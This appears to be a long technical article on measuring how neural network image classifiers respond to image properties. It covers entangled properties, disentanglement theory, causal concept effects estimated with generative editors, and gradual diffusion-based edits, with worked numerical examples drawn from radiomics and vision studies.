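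In a larger image, holding a few other properties fixed hardly reduces the ambiguity. Changing one property of a 64 by 64 image while holding five others fixed gives 6 equations for 4,096 unknown pixel changes, which leaves a 4,090-dimensional space of solutions. Holding more properties fixed shrinks this space but makes it more likely that no solution exists.

Even when a solution exists, it may be impractical. The smallest change has length 1/|r|, which grows as ∇p gets closer to being a combination of the other gradients. For example, with the previous section's attributes x₁ and x₁ + 0.1x₂, raising the second by 1 while holding the first fixed requires raising x₂ by 10, which is why the joint slope is 10 for an output of x₁ + x₂. In an image, a change this large may push pixels below 0 or above 255 before the property has changed much.

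The rank condition tests only very small changes at one image, and larger changes can succeed where it fails. For the white square in the earlier sections, the gradients of the smoothed area and the total brightness point in the same direction, so no tiny change can raise one and hold the other fixed. But widening the square by one pixel on every side and dimming it from 255 to about 239 raises the smoothed area and keeps the total brightness the same.

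### Enlarging a disc

Suppose, for example, that a disc with a radius of 10 pixels and a grey level of 100, on a black image of 64 by 64 pixels, is enlarged to a radius of 12. Its area rises by 44%, from 314 to 452 pixels (ignoring the jagged edge that square pixels produce). Total brightness is the area multiplied by the disc's mean brightness, so the total, the mean or both must change too. If the disc stays at grey level 100, total brightness also rises by 44%. To keep total brightness the same, the mean has to fall to 69.4.

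There are compromises between the two. PyRadiomics' *Radiomic Features*, the documentation of a program that computes standard measurements from medical scans, defines a quantity called energy as the sum of the squared brightness values in a region. Keeping the disc's energy constant requires a grey level of 83.3. The last column in this table is the standard deviation of brightness over the whole image, a common measure of contrast:

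| Disc | Grey level | Total brightness | Energy | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original, radius 10 | 100 | 31,416 | 3.14 million | 26.6 |
| radius 12, same grey level | 100 | 45,239 | 4.52 million | 31.3 |
| radius 12, same total brightness | 69.4 | 31,416 | 2.18 million | 21.8 |
| radius 12, same energy | 83.3 | 37,699 | 3.14 million | 26.1 |

A network that responds only to contrast would react in opposite directions to the edits in the second and third rows, and hardly at all to the edit in the fourth. Any of these edits is a fair way to "make the disc larger". Getting about the same change in output from all of them would be reasonable evidence that the grey level isn't responsible for that change. If their effects differ, reporting only one would be misleading.

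All three enlarged discs also cover more of the image, 11.0% instead of 7.7%. This changes the histogram of brightness values (the count of pixels at each grey level), because about 138 pixels change from black to grey, whatever the disc's shade of grey. A network that responds to the number of black pixels would therefore respond to every version of the edit.

On a grid of fixed size, an object's area and its share of the image are the same property in different units. Enlarging the canvas along with the disc, to about 77 by 77 pixels, would keep the share at 7.7%. But the network takes images of 64 by 64, and shrinking the new picture to that size restores the original disc.

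The black background makes this example easier than a photograph. In a photograph, enlarging the object would hide the part of the surroundings that those 138 pixels showed. Shrinking the object is harder, because someone has to invent the surroundings that it uncovers.

### Why properties change together

The disc's properties are entangled because of how people define them. Other properties are entangled because of how cameras and light work, or because of which pictures someone happened to collect. These three kinds of entanglement need different remedies.

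No editing tool and no amount of data can remove entanglement by definition. If A is an object's area, m its mean brightness and T its total brightness, then T = A × m, and the gradients obey

∇T = m∇A + A∇m

So the rank condition always fails for one of these properties when the other two are on the list. Similarly, the diameter of a disc fixes its area. One can change the diameter without changing the area if the disc need not stay round, since an ellipse 24 pixels long and 16.7 wide has the same area as the original disc. But one still cannot choose area, diameter and roundness independently.

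Choosing different definitions helps separate one property from another. PyRadiomics offers two measures of how compact a tumour is, both calculated from its volume and surface area. One is the surface area divided by the volume, which for a sphere is 3 divided by the radius, so it falls as the sphere grows even though the shape is the same. The other, sphericity, is 1 for a sphere of any size. A researcher who wants to vary size and shape separately should use sphericity.

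Small details of a formula can also tie one property to another. PyRadiomics computes energy by squaring every brightness value in a region and adding up the results. To avoid negative numbers, the user can first add a constant to each value, and the documentation suggests 2,000 for CT scans. If a region's brightness doubles from 40 to 80, its energy quadruples without the constant. With the constant, its energy rises by only 4%, because each voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel) contributes roughly 4 million at either brightness. Doubling the number of voxels doubles the energy in both cases. Energy computed with the constant therefore depends mostly on the number of voxels, and the documentation warns that it is "volume-confounded".

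Entanglement by physical cause occurs when the process that produces an image changes several properties together. When a camera moves towards an object, the object covers more pixels, may go out of focus and hides a different part of the background. None of these changes follows from the definition of another, so an editing program can separate them, for example by cutting out the object, enlarging it and pasting it back without any blur. More varied photographs can also help, but only if the photographers varied something else along with the distance, such as the focus or the zoom. An editing program can make changes that no photographer can, such as moving a lamp while leaving an object's shadow in place. However, the result may be a picture that no camera would take, and the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how it treats real photographs.

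Editing the pixels can also have a different effect from changing the scene. *Phenomenological Causality* gives the example of a picture of a dog snapping at a sausage. Most people would agree that the dog is there because of the sausage. Retouching the picture to remove the sausage leaves the dog's pixels unchanged, but removing the sausage before the photograph was taken might have meant that the dog wasn't in it either. Someone who asks how a network responds to "the presence of a sausage" therefore has to decide whether the dog should disappear too. Causal definitions of sensitivity make this decision explicit by specifying the process that generates the image and which of its causes one can change independently.

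Entanglement by correlation depends on the collection of images. In the first section's toy example, every large disc in the training pictures was bright and every small one was dim, but one can still draw a small, bright disc. Both remedies therefore work in principle, whether one collects images in which the properties vary separately or edits existing images. But editing doesn't change what the network learned, and a network that has never seen a small, bright disc may respond to one arbitrarily.

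The correlations can be strong. *CT radiomics showed no improvement beyond volume dynamics* (Akbal, Schepers and colleagues, 2026) computed 288 measures of intensity and texture for skin cancer metastases on CT scans and correlated each with lesion volume. The median absolute correlation was a moderate 0.37, but 19 measures had correlations above 0.7, and the highest was 0.98. When the researchers removed the part of each measure that volume could account for, the remaining parts still predicted the response to treatment about as well as before, so most of these measures can't simply be substitutes for volume.

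A correlation of 0.98 could reflect entanglement from the formula, the scanner or the selection of patients, and one has to look at the definitions or run a test to find out which. *Vulnerabilities of radiomics* summarises such a test on a well-known set of four measurements that predicted the survival of cancer patients, apparently in part from the texture of their tumours. Researchers recomputed the texture measurements after randomly rearranging the voxels, which destroys texture but preserves volume, and the predictions were just as good. Three of the four measurements had correlations of between 0.76 and 0.99 with tumour volume, and the whole set predicted survival no better than volume alone. According to the 2025 review *Reproducibility and interpretability in radiomics*, high correlations are why measurements that predict an outcome often don't correspond to any biological marker.

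When image properties are correlated, a model's predictions may or may not reflect that correlation. In *Multi-institutional Prognostic Modeling in Head and Neck Cancer*, the predictions of two models based on hand-designed measurements had correlations of 0.79 and 0.85 with tumour volume. The best model that used only the images had a correlation of 0.22, and it discriminated better than volume alone.

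Removing a correlation after the measurements have been taken is difficult. For breast tumours, *Enhancing the stability of CT radiomics across different volume of interest sizes* divided the measurements that rose linearly with volume by the volume, and used a statistical method to correct the others, but some of the results still correlated with volume. Another approach is to keep the property from varying. *Non-invasive liver fibrosis screening on CT images using radiomics* took all its measurements from spheres with a radius of 1.5 cm, though their measured volume could still vary slightly with the resolution of the scan. As a check, the study trained a model to detect fibrosis from that volume alone. The model scored 0.498 for regions chosen to match a biopsy (0.5 is guessing) but 0.597 for other regions, so the volume apparently still carried a little information about the patient.

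### Learning the properties from images alone

So far, someone has had to supply the list of properties. Disentangled representation learning aims to have a program find them by itself, by looking at many images and learning to describe each one with a few separate numbers, such as one for size and one for brightness. One could then change the number for size and let the program draw the result. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that images alone can't guarantee that a program will learn such a description.

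Their theorem concerns images that come from two or more underlying factors. It assumes that the factors are statistically independent and vary continuously, or more exactly, that their joint distribution has a density equal to the product of one density per factor. Under these assumptions, there are infinitely many reversible ways to mix the factors into new ones with the same joint distribution, even though each new factor depends on all of the old ones almost everywhere.

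Discs give a simple case. Let s be the size of a disc and b its brightness, each measured in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that both follow a normal distribution independently. Now define

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2

The numbers u and v are also independent and normally distributed. A program that draws discs from u and v can produce the same pictures, equally often, as one that uses size s and brightness b. But raising u by 1 while holding v fixed raises both size and brightness by 0.71. A learning method that sees only the finished pictures has no basis for favouring one description over the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this remains true even with an infinite number of images. The normal distribution makes the equivalence easy to see, but the theorem also covers other distributions, such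 as the uniform.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick good models without labels for the true factors.

The theorem rules out only a method that works for every possible generating process. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real images may have structure that a suitably designed method can exploit. The theorem also requires independent factors, although they expect a similar result to hold for dependent ones. It is a problem for anyone who trains a generator on unlabelled pictures, changes one of its latent variables, sees the object grow and concludes that the variable controls only size. Someone who already has a formula for area avoids this problem because the formula specifies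 which quantity they mean.

Additional information can rule out the mixed descriptions. The most direct kind is a label for each factor in each image, but *Learning Disentangled Latent Factors from Paired Data in Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2020) points out that such labels are difficult and costly to produce. It instead uses pairs of related data, such as food photographs and their recipes, to recover factors that correspond to savouriness, wateriness and greenness.

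Pairs of images can also be enough. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) considered two images that share some factors and differ in others, like two video frames of a robot arm in which some joints have moved. If two pictures of a disc differ only in size or only in brightness, then both u and v differ between them, even though only one factor has changed. A method that is given the number of changed factors, but not which ones changed, can therefore reject u and v.

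The proof requires strong assumptions. The factors must be independent, continuous and identically distributed, and the number that change must be fixed and known. The process that turns them into an image must be smooth and reversible, so that no two settings of the factors give the same picture. The shared factors must also vary enough from pair to pair to be told apart. If size and brightness always changed together, the method couldn't separate them. The researchers concede that these assumptions may not hold in practice, though their methods did well on five sets of images without being told how many factors had changed. Even when it works, the method recovers the factors in an arbitrary order and on arbitrary scales, so a person still has to work out which one is size.

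The kind of image pair also matters. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) distinguishes two desirable properties of a dial for size. The dial is consistent if the size stays the same whenever the dial does, even if other dials change. It is restrictive if turning it changes only the size. Pairs of images that match in size guarantee consistency, while pairs that differ only in size guarantee restrictiveness. Measuring sensitivity to size requires restrictiveness above all, but pairs that differ only in size are harder to find among ordinary photographs.

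Recent systems get their image pairs from other AI models. *Omni-Attribute* (Chen, Siarohin and colleagues, 2025) used a model that handles both images and text to list what the two images in each pair had in common and how they differed, and trained an encoder to extract one named attribute at a time. Images generated with general-purpose encoders had copied the lighting and clothing of a reference photograph when only the person's identity was wanted, which is called leakage. The new encoder reduced leakage and accepts attributes described in ordinary words. But it learned what "lighting" and "identity" mean from another model's descriptions, so properties that those descriptions do not distinguish may stay entangled in the images it helps to produce.

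## Defining sensitivity as a causal effect

Measures based on pixel gradients need a formula that computes the property from the pixels, and nobody can write one for whether an image contains a car. Goyal and colleagues don't need a formula, because they define sensitivity through the process that produces the images. Their causal concept effect, or CaCE ("concept" is their word for a property), is how much the network's average output would differ if someone forced that process to include the property rather than leave it out.

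### From the scene to the output

In their model, a scene has a list of properties, p₀ to p_k, each equal to 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. A random process h draws these values, and may make some of them occur together more often than chance would. The generating process G from the first section then makes the image x, with some random variation for everything that isn't on the list, and the output depends on x alone:

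(p₀, p₁, …, p_k) = h(noise)
x = G(p₀, p₁, …, p_k, other noise)
output = f(x)

To set p₀ to 1, one lets h draw all the values as usual, overwrites the value of p₀ with 1, and lets G make the image. The standard notation for this is do(p₀ = 1). If E_G is the average over the images that result, then

CaCE = E_G[ f(x) | do(p₀ = 1) ] − E_G[ f(x) | do(p₀ = 0) ]

Statisticians call this the average treatment effect, the quantity that a clinical trial estimates for a drug. Anyone who has the network can run it on any image, so the difficulty lies in G.

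A property such as colour can have more than two values. One then compares two of them, a and b:

CaCE(a, b) = E_G[ f(x) | do(p₀ = a) ] − E_G[ f(x) | do(p₀ = b) ]

Goyal and colleagues get a single number by setting b to the value the image already has and averaging over the alternatives. Their formula, if read as an average of differences, divides by the number of values, N, rather than the number of alternatives, N − 1. With 13 colours, it therefore gives 12/13 of the ordinary average.

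### Setting a property and observing it

Cars and bicycles tend to appear together in the street photographs from the first section, which shows why the definition sets the property instead of looking for images that have it. Goyal and colleagues suppose a correlation of 0.8 between the two. If half of the photographs contain a car and half contain a bicycle, 90% of the photographs with a car also have a bicycle, compared with 10% of those without. Suppose the network gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.95 when there is a bicycle and 0.05 when there isn't, whatever else is in the picture.

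| Photographs | Share with a bicycle | Average output for "bicycle" |
|---|---|---|
| those that happen to have a car | 90% | 0.86 |
| those that happen to have no car | 10% | 0.14 |
| all, after adding a car where there was none | 50% | 0.50 |
| all, after removing every car | 50% | 0.50 |

The observed difference is 0.72, but the causal effect is 0. The cars in the first row come with bicycles, while the added cars in the third row don't.

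Comparing otherwise similar photographs with and without cars could correct the observed difference without any editing, but it requires a list of everything that makes cars more likely and also affects the picture in some other way. Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone could complete such a list for natural photographs. Matching the pixels themselves doesn't work either, because the car affects the pixels.

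The researchers tested the distinction on computer-generated images of a single bar, which the network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green, so colour predicted orientation well. The researchers redrew each test image with the bar in the other colour, keeping its position and width, and averaged the changes in the output. With enough training images, the network made the same prediction for both colours, so the CaCE of colour was zero.

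They also calculated a score from a concept activation vector, a direction in the network's internal activations that separates examples of a property from other images. This score was 1.0 for colour, the highest possible value. When colour and orientation were unrelated in the training images, both measures were zero. The two measures aren't on the same scale, because the score counts how many images would respond to a tiny step in that direction, not how strongly. Still, it would have been wrong to conclude from the 1.0 that colour affected the network's answers.

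Correlation can also make a network look sensitive to a property it ignores. Yeh and colleagues imagine a network that responds only to the colour of an animal, in a collection where 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. A score based on correlation may be high for the property "cat", even though replacing a white cat with a white dog would not change the network's output.

A strong enough correlation did make the network use colour. When 98% of the horizontal bars and 2% of the vertical ones were red, the CaCE was 0.47, and at 99% and 1% it was 0.58. The observed differences still overstated the effect, at 0.97 and 1.00. At 60% and 40%, the CaCE was zero and the observed difference was 0.21. A perfect network that ignored colour would have an observed difference of 0.20, because more of the red bars are horizontal.

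### When one property cannot be set alone

Overwriting p₀ while leaving p₁ to p_k unchanged makes sense only if the resulting scene is possible. Goyal and colleagues state this assumption and note that it can fail when some properties are mutually exclusive. If "red bar" and "green bar" are separate properties, setting the first to 1 in an image of a green bar would require the bar to be both wholly red and wholly green. Treating colour as one property with two values avoids this conflict.

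Other conflicts are harder to avoid. Their examples of properties include "night time" and "brightness above some threshold". Setting the first to 1 in a sunny photograph while keeping the second at 1 requires a night scene that is still brighter than the threshold. Brightness is also a measurement of the finished image, so it isn't obvious what setting it would mean. G could use a stronger lamp, paler objects or a longer exposure, and the network may respond differently to each.

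A change can be hard to specify even when it is possible. To measure the effect of a doctor's gender on a network that recognises doctors, Goyal and colleagues would ideally replace every male doctor in an image with a female doctor who is dressed and positioned in the same way. It is still unclear whether the new doctor should have the same height or hair length.

### The effect depends on the process

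Goyal and colleagues attach the process G to the average in their formula because a different process gives a different quantity. A network might respond strongly to one picture of a car pasted onto every photograph, but weakly to most cars in real street photographs, where cars vary in model and position and may be partly hidden. Both results would be correct, since they are measurements of different quantities.

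The most important choice is whether changing the named property may also change other properties that it affects. In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) changed photographs of bearded men into photographs of women. The beard disappeared when the generating process included a causal link from gender to beards, but remained when it didn't.

Suppose a network detects only beards, returning 1 if there is one and 0 otherwise. In a collection of images, 20% of the men have beards and none of the women do. If setting the gender also changes the beard, the average output is 0.2 for "male" and 0 for "female", so the CaCE of gender is 0.2. If beards stay as they were, the two averages are equal and the CaCE is 0. Statisticians call the first a total effect and the second a direct effect. The total effect shows whether the network's outputs would differ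 between men and women, while the direct effect shows whether the network responds to anything about gender besides beards.

In Goyal and colleagues' equations, overwriting one property leaves all the others unchanged, so the beard stays. Confusingly, Melistas and colleagues call this kind of edit non-causal, because it ignores the links between properties.

The direction of such links also matters. Melistas and colleagues used a set of handwritten digits in which making strokes thicker changes their brightness, but making them brighter doesn't change their thickness. A network that responded only to brightness could therefore show an effect of thickness, while one that responded only to thickness would show no effect of brightness.

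None of this is measurement error. Suppose that G is the process that someone wants to ask about and G′ is the model of it that they actually use. The error of their estimate has two parts:

estimate − CaCE under G = (estimate − CaCE under G′) + (CaCE under G′ − CaCE under G)

Averaging over more images shrinks the first part but not the second, which comes from the difference between the two processes. Changing the question, for example from a direct to a total effect, changes G and therefore the correct answer.

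The second part can be large even when the pictures look good. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) describes a test with synthetic pictures of a pendulum and its shadow, where the pendulum's angle and the light's position determine the shadow. An editing model without a causal graph (a list of which properties affect which) sometimes moved the pendulum when it should have moved only the light, because the two were strongly correlated in its training images. After a change to the light, the average error in the shadow's length was 0.235 without a graph, 0.104 with an incorrect graph, and 0.051 with the correct one.

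Physics determines the correct causal graph for a pendulum, but for photographs of faces or streets someone has to assume one. In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) prove that images and their labels can't determine how a particular image would have looked if one property had been different, even when the causal relations between the properties and the image are known. They therefore settle for methods that preserve the properties a user has chosen to keep. CaCE is less demanding because it needs only the averages to be right, not each image, but a model trained on labelled photographs still isn't guaranteed, in general, to reproduce the process that produced them.

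Another approach avoids G by assuming a different causal order, in which the network first computes a score for each property from the image and then computes its output from those scores. Yeh and colleagues describe work that retrains a network to have this structure, so that one can change a property's score without changing the image. This measures how the network's own estimate of the property affects the retrained network's output, but the original network may not use the same properties.

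### Estimating the effect with an autoencoder

If a program makes the images, as with the bars, one can calculate CaCE directly. People can also make the edits. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) did this for text, using paid workers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the visit, such as the food or the noise, had been different. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. The difference in a network's output between a review and its rewritten version is an individual effect, and the average of these differences is an estimate of CaCE. *CEBaB* used the individual effects to test several methods that explain networks without such edits. Most were no better than a simple baseline that replaced the rewritten review with an existing review that had the same ratings for each aspect.

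For photographs, where neither option was practical, Goyal and colleagues trained a conditional variational autoencoder as a substitute for G. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers z, and its decoder redraws the image from z. The model is conditional because both parts also receive the image's class and the value of the property. They hoped z would then hold everything else about the image, so that changing the property's value in the decoder would change only that property in the image.

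They used the model in two ways. The decoder-only method draws a random z and decodes it twice, with the property set to 1 and to 0. It runs the network on both generated images and averages the difference in its outputs over many values of z. The other method encodes a real image, decodes it with the opposite value of the property, and compares the network's outputs for the real and generated images. This gives an estimate for each image, so one can study a chosen group, such as the images the network gets wrong.

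Three collections of images had known answers, because the researchers controlled how the images were made. Besides the bars, they used handwritten digits in 13 colours, and photographs of bathrooms and showers onto which they pasted a cut-out object, always at the same size and in the same place. They chose bathrooms and showers because networks often confuse them. With classes that were easier to tell apart, the network learned to ignore the object, and there was no effect to measure. They varied how closely the property was tied to the class, which gave four versions of the bars, seven of the digits and four of the rooms. These are the largest errors over the versions of each collection:

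| | Bars | Coloured digits | Rooms with pasted object |
|---|---|---|---|
| true CaCE | 0 to 0.58 | 0.058 to 0.094 | 0.13 to 0.69 |
| error, decoder only | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.06 |
| error, encoder and decoder | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| error, observed difference | 0.50 | 0.069 | 0.19 |

The decoder-only method did well throughout, but the method that starts from real images failed badly in some cases. In one version of the bars, it estimated 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39. In the two versions of the rooms with the strongest correlations, it did worse than the observed difference, which involves no editing. This is possibly because it compares a real image with a generated one, so any blur or distortion from the autoencoder counts as part of the property's effect. In the decoder-only method, both images have been through the decoder.

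These tests were also fairly easy, because the autoencoder only had to learn to recolour a bar or a digit, or to add one object in a fixed position. Even so, the autoencoder's quality mattered, since replacing a simple encoder with a convolutional one brought the digit estimates between 8% and 49% closer to the true values.

Photographs of celebrities were a harder case because nobody knew the true effect. The networks classified faces as male or female, and the property was blonde hair. The researchers compared their estimates with those from StarGAN, another generative model, which makes realistic changes to hair colour. The method that starts from real images came within 0.01 of StarGAN in all five versions, while the decoder-only method was off by up to 0.09. This reverses the order in the table, but the StarGAN figures also came from comparing real images with generated ones, so the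 agreement may partly reflect the shared design. If both models also altered make-up when they changed the hair, their estimates would agree but both be wrong.

Goyal and colleagues therefore suggest two checks for cases without a known answer, which they tried on the coloured digits. The first treats the class itself as the property. Changing a 3 into a 7 should have a very large effect on a network that recognises digits. Their measure averages the absolute changes in the ten class probabilities. Its maximum is 0.2, because moving all of the probability from one digit to another changes two of the ten by 1. They measured 0.152. The second check gives each image a random label, whose effect should be zero, and they measured 0.003.

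Failing either check would suggest that the estimates are badly wrong, but the researchers point out that passing doesn't show they are right. Neither check would catch an autoencoder that tends to add a bicycle whenever it draws a car. The random label isn't correlated with anything, so the autoencoder has no correlated property to add when that label changes. A better check for leakage would use a property correlated with the class that the network is known to ignore, such as colour in the less biased bars.

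### What later editing models changed

These results date from 2019, and generative models have improved much since then. Melistas and colleagues found in 2024 that plain variational autoencoders blurred photographs of faces, while hierarchical ones, which have many layers of latent variables, kept far more detail. They passed faces through each model without editing them and measured the perceptual distance from the originals, where 0 means no visible difference. The distance was 0.282 for the plain autoencoder and 0.122 for the hierarchical one.

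But the hierarchical model at first ignored the face labels, so the researchers trained it further, using classifiers that checked whether each edit had succeeded. A generator that ignores the label for a property produces the same image for both values, so the CaCE would be zero for any network, even one that relied only on that property.

Diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise, have since become the most common editing tools. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) argued that they were worse than hierarchical autoencoders at preserving the rest of an image. *Causal-Adapter*, which adds a causal graph to a diffusion model, later reduced the perceptual distance for unedited faces to 0.017. Researchers already use diffusion models to make estimates much like CaCE. For example, *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) scores each property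 by the average difference in a classifier's output between edited and unedited images. Penzel and Denzler extend the idea to gradual edits. For a property with two values, their measure is the size of the same difference for a single image.

Better pictures don't necessarily mean more selective edits. *Causal-Adapter* scored 0.310 on a measure of unintended changes to a face (lower is better), slightly worse than the plain autoencoder's 0.299. An early version also gave women male facial features when it added a beard. A network that responded to those features would have seemed sensitive to beards. Two additional training techniques reduced the problem, and the final version could draw a woman with a beard.

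## Gradual edits with image-editing models, and what else they change

Comparing a network's outputs at only two values of a property misses any changes in between. Penzel and Denzler give the example of a network that judges whether people are young, and a photograph of a young person with brown hair. As an image-editing model turns the hair grey, the network may become less confident that the person is young. Its confidence may return once the hair is completely white, because some young people dye their hair platinum blonde. If the probability of "young" over five such pictures is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, someone who compares only the first and last will wrongly conclude that hair colour has no effect.

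### From an instruction to a score

To make a series of this kind, Penzel and Denzler use an image-editing model that follows written instructions, such as "change the fur color to black". It is a diffusion model. Each time it removes some noise, it estimates the noise once with the instruction and once without, and combines the two estimates:

noise estimate = e(without) + s × [e(with) − e(without)]

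The number s is called the guidance scale. If the two estimates for a pixel are 0.20 without the instruction and 0.23 with it, a scale of 1 gives 0.23 and a scale of 10 gives 0.50. Raising s exaggerates whatever the instruction changes. A separate scale controls how closely the result resembles the original photograph, and the researchers usually keep it fixed.

In one experiment they raised s from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, which makes 92 pictures of the same animal with gradually darker fur. They run the network on each picture and estimate how fast its output is changing there from the pictures on either side:

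f′(xₖ) ≈ [f(xₖ₊₁) − f(xₖ₋₁)] / 2

score = average over k of |f′(xₖ)|

This score is the expected property gradient magnitude. A score of 0.01 means the output moves by about 0.01 per step, up or down. In the hair example, the five rates are −0.2, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.2. The first and last rates are plain differences because those pictures have only one neighbour. The score is 0.16, although the output is the same at both endpoints.

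The formula above can miss changes in output from one picture to the next. If the output alternated between 0.4 and 0.6, the pictures on either side of any picture would have the same output, so the formula would give 0 everywhere except at the two ends. For a zigzag like this, Penzel and Denzler instead subtract each output from the next one.

The steps are also measured on the guidance scale, not in the property itself. Dividing the same edit into twice as many steps roughly halves the score, so two scores are comparable only if the series have the same length and range. Equal steps of guidance needn't change the picture equally. With identical settings, the fur of some animals began to darken much earlier in the series than that of others. Calculating the sensitivity per unit of darkness requires measuring the fur's darkness in every picture and dividing by the change in darkness, as in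 the path sensitivity described earlier.

### What the permutation test establishes

Outputs that vary randomly also produce a high score. Penzel and Denzler therefore shuffle the outputs 10,000 times, recompute the score each time, and call the original series significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffles give a score as extreme.

An extreme score can be unusually low as well as unusually high, so the test has to look at both tails, and Penzel and Denzler note that theirs does. Suppose ten outputs rise steadily from 0.500 to 0.509 and, for simplicity, the score is the average jump from one output to the next, which is 0.001. In a random order, the average jump is about 0.0037. Only the rising order and its reverse have an average jump as small as 0.001, and a shuffle produces one of them about once in 1.8 million attempts. The series is therefore highly significant because its score is unusually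 low.

So a significant result means that the output changes in an orderly way as the edit proceeds. The change may be small, and the result doesn't show which change in the picture caused it.

### Cats, dogs and fur colour

The main test of the method used photographs of cats and dogs. Penzel and Denzler trained one network on ordinary photographs, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. They then used the image-editing model to darken the fur of a light dog and, separately, to darken the background.

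| Training photographs | Accuracy on all test photographs | Accuracy on dark cats, light dogs | Accuracy on light cats, dark dogs | Fur score | Background score | Label changes with fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 90.7% | 92.5% | 89.2% | .0099 | .00060 | no |
| dark cats, light dogs | 69.4% | 93.9% | 45.8% | .0109 | .00006 | yes |
| light cats, dark dogs | 70.9% | 48.5% | 92.8% | .0110 | .00013 | yes |

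Both biased networks are slightly less accurate than guessing when the fur colours are reversed, which clearly shows their bias. The bias also shows for this dog, because darkening its fur changed the answers of both biased networks but not that of the unbiased one. Darkening the background didn't change any network's answer.

The fur scores separate the networks much less clearly. The unbiased network scores .0099, about 90% of the others' scores. This may be because the score counts all movement in the output, regardless of direction. If the scores refer to the roughly 90 steps in the description, the unbiased network's output moved a total of about 0.9. The output is a probability between 0 and 1 and never crossed 0.5, so it must have moved back and forth to cover that distance, perhaps partly because of small random differences between one edited picture and the next. The biased networks'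 outputs moved about 1.0 in total, roughly what a single change from one answer to the other would produce. The score should therefore be reported with a plot of the output, or at least the difference between its endpoints.

The gap was wider when the researchers averaged the outputs over ten photographs before computing the score. For light dogs, the scores were .0060 for the unbiased network and .0086 and .0089 for the biased ones. For dark cats, whose fur the editor turned white, the scores were .0064 for the unbiased network and .0121 and .0108 for the biased ones. Again, only the biased networks changed their answers on average.

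All three background scores are significant, even the .00006, which amounts to a total change of about half a percentage point over 90 steps. Anyone who wants to claim that a network is insensitive to the background therefore needs to choose a tolerance in advance and can't rely on this kind of test to give a nonsignificant result.

### One face during training

Penzel and Denzler also tracked the score during training. They trained eight kinds of network to tell young faces from old ones, using celebrity photographs in which grey hair is rare among the young. After each of 100 rounds of training, they turned the hair grey in a photograph of one young person and computed the score. For each kind of network, they compared a version pretrained on a large general collection of photographs with one that started from random weights.

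The two versions of a network called DenseNet ended with similar accuracies, 85.8% with the head start and 84.2% without it, but their average hair scores were .0319 and .0033. Greying the hair changed the first version's label in 86 of the 101 checks (one before training and one after each round), but changed the second version's label in only 5. Both versions classified the unedited photograph correctly after every round, so their answers on that photograph would not have revealed the difference. The first version's score also varied widely from one round to the next, so a measurement after round 60 may not describe the network after round 61.

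Significance again had little to do with the size of the effect. One randomly initialized network gave a significant result in all 101 checks, but its label changed in only one. Another never learned the task and performed at chance, yet 19 of its 101 results were significant, even though its average score was .00001.

For a second young person, greying the hair had almost no effect on any of the networks. The researchers suspect that visible make-up, which is common among the faces labelled young, outweighed the hair. A score for one photograph is a local measure, and these two photographs lead to opposite conclusions about whether the networks use hair colour.

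### Series without an editing model

The score needs only an ordered series of pictures, which can come from anywhere. In a widely used archive of skin photographs, many pictures of harmless moles contain large coloured patches that the doctors in one study of children had stuck next to the moles. A network can learn to treat a patch as a sign of health. Penzel and Denzler cut such patches out of other photographs and blended them into ten pictures of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, using five patches for each picture. These are the average scores:

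| Network | General photographs only | Trained without patches | Trained with patches on half of the harmless moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | .00062 | .00061 | .00531 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | .00066 | .00018 | .00495 |
| ConvNeXt-S | .00081 | .00001 | .00519 |
| ViT-B/16 | .00129 | .00016 | .00208 |

In every row, the network that had seen patches on harmless moles responded most. On average, adding a patch made the first three networks in that column call the melanoma harmless. The fourth, a vision transformer, kept its answer. This agrees with a separate test on unedited pictures without patches, in which the transformer lost about 4 percentage points of accuracy and the others lost between 6 and 8. The blending experiment is relatively clean because the pixels outside the patch don't change.

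For the other example, they photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus, each through a full turn on a turntable. The network was CLIP, which converts pictures and written descriptions into lists of numbers and measures how similar those lists are. The output was the average similarity between the picture and ten descriptions of an animal.

All the scores were significant, ranging from .0009 to .0018, but CLIP still matched every picture to the right animal. The similarity for the stegosaurus was highest when the toy stood sideways and lowest when it faced towards or away from the camera. The elephant and the giraffe peaked just after half a turn, so no single angle was best. The researchers also turned a computer model of a frog upside down, which lowered the similarity.

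These photographs are unedited, so they contain no editing errors. But turning a toy also changes its outline, the area it covers and which parts are visible. The result shows that the output depends on how the toy stands in front of the camera. It doesn't separate the effect of orientation from the effect of, say, the silhouette's area.

### Leakage as a sum

An edit that changes properties it was meant to leave alone has leakage, and a formula helps to see how much damage this does. Suppose that an edit changes the intended property p by Δp and the others, q₁, q₂ and so on, by Δq₁, Δq₂ and so on. For small changes, the output then changes by

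Δf ≈ (sensitivity to p) × Δp + Σⱼ (sensitivity to qⱼ) × Δqⱼ

where each sensitivity assumes that the other listed properties stay fixed. The first term is what the researcher wants to know, and the sum is the error due to leakage. A term of the sum is zero if the editor leaves that property alone or if the network doesn't respond to it. The same editor can therefore be harmless for one network and badly misleading for another.

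Imagine an edit that changes an object's colour in ten steps and also raises the brightness of the picture by 4 units. Three invented networks respond as follows:

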